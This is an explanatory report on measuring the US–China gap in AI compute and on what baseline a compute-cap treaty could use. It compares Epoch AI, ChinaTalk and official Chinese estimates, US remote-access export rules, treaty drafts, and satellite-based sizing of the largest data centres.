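# How large is the US–China gap in AI compute, and what baseline could a treaty use?

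## What is a compute baseline, and what has to be decided to set one?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. Researchers who want the two governments to slow or halt it often propose doing so through compute, because the chips are expensive and specialised and a frontier model needs thousands of them. One way would be a compute cap, an agreed limit on how much AI compute a country may hold.

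A cap of that kind needs a baseline, which is the figure, at a stated date and in a stated unit, used to set a country's permitted amount. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on one, and published estimates differ by a factor of two or more depending on what was counted. Better intelligence would narrow the spread but not remove it, because part of the disagreement is about definitions. Setting a baseline requires deciding which chips count, whether idle ones do, how to add up chips of different speeds, and which country a chip belongs to when an American company owns it and a Chinese company uses it.

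### Chips, stocks and flows

An AI chip (or accelerator) is a processor specialised for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. It therefore bases its obligations on the combined speed of a cluster.

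A country's stock is all the AI compute it holds at a given date. Its flow is what it produces or acquires in a period, usually a year. For example, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the methods page of a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon deployed about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which it designs itself, in 2024 and about 2 million in 2025. These yearly flows add up to a stock of about 2.5 million at the end of 2025, for which the page gives a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

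Next year's stock will be this year's, plus the new flow, minus whatever has gone out of service. Owners scrap old chips, resell them or store them in a warehouse, and whoever sets a baseline must decide how to count each case. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken and surplus chips still count until inspectors certify their destruction. Whoever sets the baseline must also decide when new chips start to count. For the American chipmaker AMD, You and colleagues count what the company has sold, and they warn that a chip may start work in a data centre only some time later. A baseline dated 31 December would therefore be higher if it included chips that had been sold but not yet installed.

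### Adding up unequal chips

A plain count of chips would mislead because chips differ in speed. You et al. estimate that Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an Nvidia H100, and that Amazon's older chips are roughly a quarter as fast as a Trainium2. Estimators therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by an H100's. "8-bit" is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.

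The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China under US export rules. Nvidia rates it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 1,979 trillion for the H100.

296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.1496 H100e per chip

1,500,000 × 0.1496 ≈ 224,000 H100e

Amazon's 2.5 million Trainium2 chips convert in the same way to nearly 1.7 million H100e. They outnumber the H20s in the example by less than two to one but have more than seven times the total compute.

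These ratings are theoretical maximums, and some involve guesswork. You et al. found no published 8-bit rating for Huawei's Ascend 910C, so they assume it is about double the 16-bit rating. The unit also leaves out memory. Scher et al. accept that memory is important in training but judge that it matters less than raw speed. Leaving memory out would help some countries more than others.

US export law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), and the treaty draft repeats its formula:

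TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the multiplied numbers

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-accumulate steps per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. An H20's TPP at 8 bits is 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, again 0.15 of an H100's.

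The two measures agree here because the H100 and H20 both run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. They would differ for a hypothetical chip that performs 495 trillion operations per second on both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Under Epoch's method, it would count as 0.25 H100e, but its TPP would be 7,920, half that of an H100. Scher and colleagues also use the term "H100-equivalent" but define it at 16 bits, so the chip would count as 0.5 under their draft. If a treaty used "H100-equivalent" without specifying a bit length, the count for such chips would be uncertain by a factor of two.

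### Which country does a chip belong to?

A counting rule assigns each chip to a country by its owner, location or user. A chip that an American company owns and uses in Texas is American under all three rules. But if an American cloud company owns a chip in a Malaysian data centre and rents it to a Chinese firm, the chip is American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. Counting by location would leave it out of a US–China comparison.

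American law on this case has recently changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside those controls because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance. The bureau changed its position in November 2026, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to stop data centres in third countries being used to get around the existing restrictions.

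The new rule's test depends on who uses the computing capacity. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This threshold equals the capacity of about 758 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for such companies.

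Location and ownership also matter. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia now need a licence because of their destination, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records an exclusion for qualifying recipients with American headquarters. The chip in the example could therefore be exempt from this licence requirement because its owner is American, but still be subject to the other because its tenant is Chinese.

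An export regulator can mix the tests like this because it only has to decide who needs a licence. A baseline has to count each chip once, under one country. If the United States declared the chips its companies own and China declared the chips its companies use, both would count the chip in Malaysia. If the United States declared the chips on its territory and China declared the chips its companies own, neither would count it.

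### Four forms of cap

How precise the baseline must be depends on the cap. As an invented example, suppose country A holds 10 million H100e and country B is estimated to hold 2 million but might hold 3 million, because some of its chips are hard to trace.

| Form of cap | Terms in the example | A may hold | B may hold | B may hold, if its stock was really 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Each country stays at its own level | 10 million | 2 million | 3 million |
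| Fixed ratio | 5 to 2, with A held at 10 million | 10 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Common ceiling | 6 million each | 6 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Agreed growth | 20% a year, position after three years | 17.3 million | 3.5 million | 5.2 million |

Of the possible limits, a freeze depends most on the baseline. It needs an absolute figure for each country, taken at the same date and under the same counting rule, and each country may keep as many chips as are counted. In the table, counting the uncertain million chips would raise B's allowance by half. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from nuclear arms control, the 1972 SALT I agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers.

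With a fixed ratio, the parties need one absolute number as an anchor, here A's 10 million, and can bargain over the rest. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked this way, setting capital-ship tonnage for Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. One advantage of a ratio is that an error inflating both stocks by the same percentage cancels out. But if negotiators copy the ratio from the existing stocks, they get 5:1, or 10:3 if the higher figure for B is right, so they still have to agree on the count.

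In principle, a treaty can set a common ceiling without figures for each country's stock. The START I treaty of 1991 gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same limit, 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. But the effect of a ceiling on each side depends on what it already has. If A has 10 million H100e and B has 2 million, a ceiling of 6 million requires A to give up 4 million and lets B triple its holdings. A ceiling of 10 million requires no cuts from A and lets B expand its holdings fivefold. Neither government would sensibly choose a ceiling without an estimate of the other's stock.

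Agreed growth requires everything a freeze requires, plus a growth rate. Any error in the starting figure grows with the allowance, so an uncertainty of 1 million H100e in B's total becomes 1.7 million after three years. If both countries grow by the same percentage, the ratio stays at 5:1, but the gap widens from 8 million to 13.8 million H100e over those three years. If each country instead adds 1 million H100e a year, the gap stays at 8 million and the ratio falls to 13:5.

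An equal limit on the flow of new chips would gradually become an equal limit on stock. If a fifth of all chips wear out each year, A needs 2 million H100e of new chips a year to maintain its stock, and B needs 400,000. An equal allowance of 2 million a year would therefore hold A at 10 million, while B would rise to 3.6 million in the first year and eventually approach 10 million too.

### What the treaty drafts specify

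*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses "compute cap" to mean a limit on individual AI systems, not on a country's stock of chips. States would prohibit any system that took more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) to develop, and would regulate those above 10^21. FLOP here measures the total arithmetic that goes into a model, whereas H100e measures how fast a stock of chips can do arithmetic. States would also report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, but the proposal does not set a permitted stock for any country or give a figure from which to calculate one.

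The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2025 draft also starts with limits on single training runs, but it regulates hardware much more extensively. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, and it requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10^22 FLOP. To enforce these rules, Scher and colleagues would require every cluster larger than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility.

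The threshold of 16 was chosen to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone whose undeclared chips fall below the threshold could therefore do a small training run, but a prohibited one would take impractically long.

Each party would submit a register of the clusters in its jurisdiction, listing the location, type and quantity of their chips. The register would be due within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and updated at least every 90 days. In practice, going by jurisdiction means counting chips by location, so Malaysia, if it joined, would list the rented chip from the earlier example.

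None of this caps a country's total compute. The articles on training, chip consolidation and chip production would let a party hold 1 million H100e or 20 million, provided that inspectors could monitor them. The closest provision to a cap is a paragraph on production. It says that an Executive Council (at first the United States and China, deciding by consensus) may, but need not, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, with room for replacement and "modest expansion". The paragraph sets no number and does not divide the limit between countries. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, has the same definition of an H100-equivalent and the same training limits, but its council has 15 members.

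Adding up the first round of entries in the registers would still give a declared stock for each country, excluding small clusters. A national cap lacks such a figure, and the registers would provide it more or less incidentally, though the other side might not believe it.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments do talk about AI, but on narrower terms. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes what each government published about the arrangement, and neither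 passage mentions chips or compute.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described some of the agenda in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him on a direct channel for prompt warnings, an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, and keeping human judgement in command. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for notifying incidents was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. The technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo pointed out in the same article that even this mechanism would require the two sides to negotiate a threshold for how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

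Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Trump's position is unclear. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations.

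None of these accounts records a proposal from either government to limit national stocks of AI compute. They do discuss chips, but as something Washington can withhold. In the interview about the Shenzhen meeting, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that the United States had curtailed remote access.

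## How much of the world's AI compute does each country hold?

No inspectors have counted either country's AI chips. China publishes an official total for its computing power, and the other national figures come from outside researchers. Their estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 range from about 5% to about 14%. Most of the difference arises because some researchers count the chips Chinese companies own, which gives a much lower number than counting the chips those companies can use.

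Most of these estimates rest on one world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up the chips sold by the main designers, currently Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Huawei, Nvidia and Google. Few of them publish chip numbers, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's from revenue. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of over 15 million H100e in January 2026, and by April analysts were using 20 million. That month Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the total in its ownership dataset by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. The 20 million figure is rounded and leaves out most of China's smaller chip designers.

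### Counting by owner

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides these sales among the buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates, capital spending and data on large data centres. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that has fallen over time. That is about 1.1 million H100e out of a world stock of 20 million.

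The largest owners are the biggest American data-centre companies, known as hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts their combined share of the world's AI compute at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around 5 million H100 equivalents, four to five times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

In this dataset, "China" means mainland companies buying through official channels. According to the Epoch AI FAQ, this covers the Nvidia and AMD chips that American rules allowed them to buy, anything sold in 2022 before the first controls, and Huawei's own chips, which Epoch assumes stay mostly in the mainland. Epoch added smuggled chips on 30 April as a separate category that users of the explorer have to switch on. The dataset assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, whoever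 the customer is. The same rule applies to American firms, so OpenAI and Anthropic are listed as owning very little compute, though they use a great deal.

The 71% covers only the five companies, so it is not an American total. It leaves out Elon Musk's xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave, the US national laboratories and every other American owner. Epoch puts most of these in a category called "Other", together with European, Gulf and Asian buyers, and does not break it down by country. The published shares therefore show only that American companies owned at least 71% and at most about 94%.

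The dataset counts a chip once the vendor delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so some chips in the end-2025 figures were probably not yet installed.

Epoch's intervals come from simulations that vary both the total number of chips and each owner's share. Epoch warns against comparing two owners' intervals as if they were independent, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would shift most owners' estimates together. That error would largely cancel out in a fixed ratio, unlike an error in the count of Huawei chips, which are now the larger source of China's AI compute.

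### Counting by location

In October 2026 Epoch released a second dataset, in which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz use customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips end up. They estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch last updated the dataset on 12 November.

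*Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, relays figures showing that the American share of each year's new compute was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, which implies that the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

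The closeness of this 72% to the hyperscalers' 71% is a coincidence. The 72% covers all compute that arrived in the United States, for any owner, between 2022 and June 2026, while the 71% covers what five companies owned worldwide at the end of 2025. The annual US shares were nearer 60% in the early years and never exceeded about 72% up to 2025, so the share of compute located in the United States at the end of 2025 must have been somewhat lower than 72%, probably in the high 60s. If both datasets are right, five American companies owned slightly more compute than the whole country contained, which is possible because they also build data centres abroad.

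China's share is about 10% by location but just over 5% by owner. The location figure comes from customs data and has a later date, which should have made it lower. Smuggled chips probably explain most of the difference, because they are physically in China and some of them show up in trade data. Another Epoch analysis found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Adding Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips to the owned ones brings China's share to about 9%, close to the customs figure.

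By location, the American share is 72% and China's is 10%, so the United States leads by about seven to one. China's share excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Counting by user

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* comes closest to counting compute by who uses it. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, which covers Chinese technology and policy, published the estimate in spring 2026. He adds the chips in China to the chips abroad that Chinese companies can access through the cloud, measuring both in H100e as Epoch defines it.

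| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100e) | Stated 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first line is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies. Nearly half of it is 1.5 million H20s, the slowed-down Nvidia chip from the earlier example, and another quarter is 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China for about a year until the rules changed in October 2023. The smuggled and rented lines come from simulations whose inputs involve a lot of guesswork. While working on the estimate, Zakaria raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of one alleged smuggling plot. He does not subtract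 chips that have burned out.

The published range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is too wide for a 90% interval and is better read as a range of extremes. Its limits are the sums of the four components' lower ends (1.75 million before rounding) and upper ends (4.8 million), so the total would reach either limit only if all four components were at the same end of their ranges at once. If the components' errors were independent, a rough calculation (the square root of the summed squares of the deviations) would give about 2.2 to 4.0 million. They may not be independent, since a company that cannot smuggle chips may rent more of them.

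A day later, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino published a check from the opposite direction. The demand-side half of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much work Chinese AI systems do and then how many chips that work would take.

He starts with inference, which means running finished models for users. He estimates that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds and surveillance together need about 237,000 H100e running continuously, and he assumes that inference chips are busy 55% of the time. For training, he scales up from the computing time that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model to get 298 million H100e-hours a year for the whole country. A training chip supplies 2,336 hours a year if it works for four months at 80% utilisation. Finally, he divides by 20% to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or not yet installed.

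237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference

298,000,000 ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e for training

(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The result matches the supply-side count almost exactly, but the match depends on the 20% figure. Corvino based that figure on conversations and on ranges others had proposed, and he considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

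It is also unclear what the 20% is a percentage of. Corvino describes it as the share of China's fleet that is operating at a given moment. But the 559,000 H100e he divides by 20% already includes idle chips, because he calculated it by assuming that inference chips are busy only 55% of the time. By his figures, an average of about 271,000 H100e is operating at any moment, with 237,000 used for inference and about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives less than 1.4 million, about half his result. His 2.8 million follows only if the 20% is the share of chips that have been put into service, in which case four out of five Chinese AI chips would not be in any working cluster.

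The two counts were made by colleagues, who both say that they compared numbers only after finishing. Their inputs are mostly different, since one counts chips and the other counts workloads. But one contested assumption can move the workload count from about 1 million to 5.6 million, so it would have agreed with almost any sensible supply-side figure. It makes a Chinese stock of 10 million look unlikely, but does little to show that 2.8 million is a better estimate than 2 million or 4 million. Corvino accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the pair as 2.5 to 2.8 million and warned that a single aggregate captures only part of the picture.

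ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from late November 2026, uses a newer model and estimates that rented compute makes up roughly a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in April. It also estimates that the rented chips suitable for training the most advanced models equal about 1.2 million H100s. If the whole rented pool is about that size, China's total in November would be near 6 million H100e, more than twice the spring estimate. Some of the increase must come from new chips, but some may come from the change in model, so the two estimates don't give a reliable growth rate.

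### An older count of known supercomputers

Many articles still quote a split of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and co-authors, who compiled a list of machines going back to 2019 and added up their performance by country. The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the shares can be applied to the whole world only if Chinese and American machines are equally easy to find.

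Epoch's data on AI clusters probably undercount China's compute. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used the data up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little about its infrastructure. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters up to 2030.

The series is useful as history because it starts three years before the customs data. But Pilz and his co-authors doubt its figure of 40% for China's share in early 2022. The sample is so small that a few large machines can move a country's share by many percentage points. Anyone who used the series to argue that the United States has overtaken China, or that export controls cut China's share from 40% to 15%, would be relying on its weakest observation.

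Other sources give different splits. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), a consultancy's note, cites Epoch for shares of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China. It also mentions a RAND assessment that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be tenfold. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) cites estimates from Stanford and elsewhere that put the US share of global capacity between 50% and 75%. These figures use different methods and dates, so averaging them would be meaningless.

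### China's official figure

China had 1.59 million petaFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, the Chinese government's data agency. That equals 1,590 exaFLOPS, or 1,590 billion billion operations per second. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council (CCPIT), takes the figure from the agency's annual report on digital development.

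The published total comes without a bit length, so the conversion could use either of the H100's ratings.

At 16 bits: 1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

At 8 bits: 1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 0.8 million H100e

On a world stock of 20 million, China would hold 8% in the first case and 4% in the second.

Some evidence suggests that the official total is a 16-bit figure. Tao labels an earlier official figure, 788 exaFLOPS for June 2025, as 16-bit. The 16-bit reading also gives 1.6 million H100e, which is close to outside estimates of the chips physically in China. Those estimates come to about 1.8 million, using either ChinaTalk's numbers without rented chips or Epoch's with smuggled ones. The 8-bit reading would put the official total below even the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch thinks Chinese companies acquired legally.

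But the official total rose surprisingly fast in late 2025. In late August the head of the same agency put it at 780,000 petaFLOPS (780 exaFLOPS), according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The end-of-year total is twice that. The research firm IDC had expected only 1,037 exaFLOPS by then, Tao writes. China may really have doubled its capacity in a few months, or the agency may have widened its definition of intelligent computing. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings would also double the total without any new chips, since 788 × 2 is 1,576, but this explanation is only a guess from the arithmetic. Growth slowed sharply afterwards. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) quotes the industry ministry's figure for the end of March, which is 18% above the December total. The two figures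 come from different parts of the government, so even that comparison is shaky.

China's own planning targets do not help much. A government compute plan, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, aimed for more than 300 exaFLOPS of all kinds of compute by 2025, with 35% of it "intelligent", or about 105 exaFLOPS. The reported total is 15 times higher, a large difference even during a boom, which suggests that the plan and the later reports may not have counted the same things.

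### Putting the figures on one scale

The main estimates differ much less when they use the same world total and date. The table below takes the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 as the world total. China's first row is Epoch AI's ownership estimate. The second adds Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The third adds ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million rented H100e. For the United States, the table uses the five hyperscalers' 71% share, because no source gives a complete American total by owner.

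| Chips counted for China | China (million H100e) | China's share | Five US hyperscalers (million H100e) | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, through official channels | 1.1 | just over 5% | 14.2 | 13 to 1 |
| Plus smuggled | 1.8 | 9% | 14.2 | 8 to 1 |
| Plus rented | 2.8 | 14% | 13.2 to 14.2 | 5 to 1 |

The American column changes only in the last row, where the user rule moves any chips that Chinese companies rent from the hyperscalers to the Chinese side. The number of rented chips that belong to the five hyperscalers is unknown, so the table shows both limits. The ratio is 5.1 to 1 if they own none of the chips and 4.7 to 1 if they own all of them. Subtracting these chips from the American column hardly changes the ratio, because a million H100e is a small part of the American stock, though it is more than a third of the Chinese one.

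A full count by user would also remove the chips that American cloud companies rent to customers in Europe, India and elsewhere, and add the chips that American companies rent from foreign owners. There are no published figures for either. Smuggled chips need no such correction in this table if they come from the "Other" category rather than the hyperscalers' stock.

All three ratios leave out American owners other than the five, which biases them downward. If every chip not in the Chinese column were American, the ratios would be 17, 10 and 6 to 1. The choice of counting rule still affects the ratios more than the unknown nationality of the "Other" owners does.

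China's 2.8 million in the last row is nearly the same as ChinaTalk's total because two differences cancel out. Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips is about 200,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, but ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's chip unit, that Epoch's ownership estimate left out. Taking the larger figure in both cases would give China 3 million, or 15%. Some chips may also have been counted twice, which would make China's total too high, because ChinaTalk's rented compute includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, and Epoch may already treat some of those chips as Chinese-owned.

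The error margins are much larger than these adjustments. If the numbers of smuggled and rented chips were both at the low ends of their intervals, China would have 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world's stock, and the hyperscalers' lead would be about 7 to 1. If both were at the high ends, China would have 4.5 million, or more than 22%, and the lead would be about 3 to 1. The first row is fairly reliable because it depends mostly on company accounts and estimates of Huawei's output.

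These figures are for 31 December 2025 and are already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100e, a tenth of the entire world stock in the table. China's total could also change abruptly. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, describes a congressional disclosure that Washington had approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If each were about as fast as an H100, delivering them would add around 80% to the 1.1 million H100e in the first row. However, the orders Mathur lists were marked "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped sending its licensed chips to China.

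## How large are the biggest AI data centres in each country?

The size of a country's largest AI data centre sets a rough limit on the training run that a developer can do in one place. Location matters because chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, which they can do much faster over short links. A country's total compute doesn't show how much of it is in one place, since a million H100e could be on a single campus or spread across a hundred buildings in different provinces.

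Suppose a training run takes 10^27 operations and the chips work at half their rated speed. The run would take about 8 days at the largest American site, which has 1,475,000 H100e, and about 95 days at a Chinese site with 123,000 H100e. A smaller site can therefore still do a large run, but the developer waits much longer. The biggest runs may soon need more computing power than any current site has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated that, if trends continued, the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years.

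A developer doesn't always have a whole site to itself. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that operators can divide a facility among several users and jobs. Three companies share Colossus 2, the largest American site.

### Estimating compute from satellite images

Epoch AI's directory covers 99 AI data centres, mostly in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers start from news, company announcements and earlier databases, then look for each site in satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that most sites need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

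The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. Two calculations then lead from heat to a number of chips, which they convert to H100e in the usual way:

IT power = total cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

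IT power is the electrical capacity the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. For the second calculation, the researchers need to know which chips the data centre uses. If nobody has disclosed this, they infer it from the chips the owner was buying about three months earlier.

Epoch's cooling method has worked well where Epoch could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch can't use the method on them.

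The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out another weakness: Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. Anyone repeating the work would have to learn that part on their own.

Assuming the wrong chip can cause a larger error than misjudging the cooling. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, at 130,000 H100e. A month later, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gave only 32,000, assuming that the site uses Nvidia's slow H20. Satellite images showed snow in the fan openings of some chillers, which suggested that those chillers were off, but the images can't show which chips are in the racks.

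### The largest American sites

The table gives Epoch's most recent estimates for the five largest American data centres and three Chinese ones. The American figures are from late November 2026, and the Chinese figures are from updates between July and early November.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Compute (H100e) | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 |
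| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1,210 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | possibly ByteDance | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 MW | 190 |

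The ranking depends on whether sites are measured by power or by compute. New Carlisle is second by power but third by compute because it runs on Amazon's own chips, which do less work per megawatt than Nvidia's latest. The difference is larger for the Chinese sites. Horinger has 14% of Colossus 2's power but only 5.5% of its compute, so China would look stronger under a treaty that counted megawatts than under one that counted compute.

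Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's xAI is now called. The estimate of its size is unusually well supported because the company described the site in a filing with the US securities regulator. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses that filing to estimate about 440,000 Nvidia chips by June 2026, drawing roughly 830 MW. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that gives 1.1 million H100e. Epoch's separate power estimates were about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the gas turbines.

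The increase to 1,475,000 H100e came later in the year. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counts about 1,300 MW of generating capacity at Colossus 2 in *Colossus 1 & 2*, with more under construction. Epoch now attributes almost as much, 1,246 MW, to the computing hardware alone. Unless more turbines have started up since Cleanview's count, the site could not run all its chips and their cooling at full power.

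Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in its data was then a Google data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1, Musk's first Memphis site, reached 100,000 the next month. Amazon's New Carlisle site had 300,000 by June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 by May 2026. The latest figure, 27 months after the Colossus 1 record, is nearly 15 times as large, which fits the trend.

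Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that power doubles every ten months, more slowly than compute, because newer chips do more work per megawatt. Compute at the largest site has also grown faster than new capacity worldwide, which doubles about every nine months. An earlier series, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a nine-month doubling time for the leading machines between 2019 and 2025, so growth at the largest sites seems to have sped up. However, the earlier series covers supercomputers, while Epoch's directory covers whole campuses.

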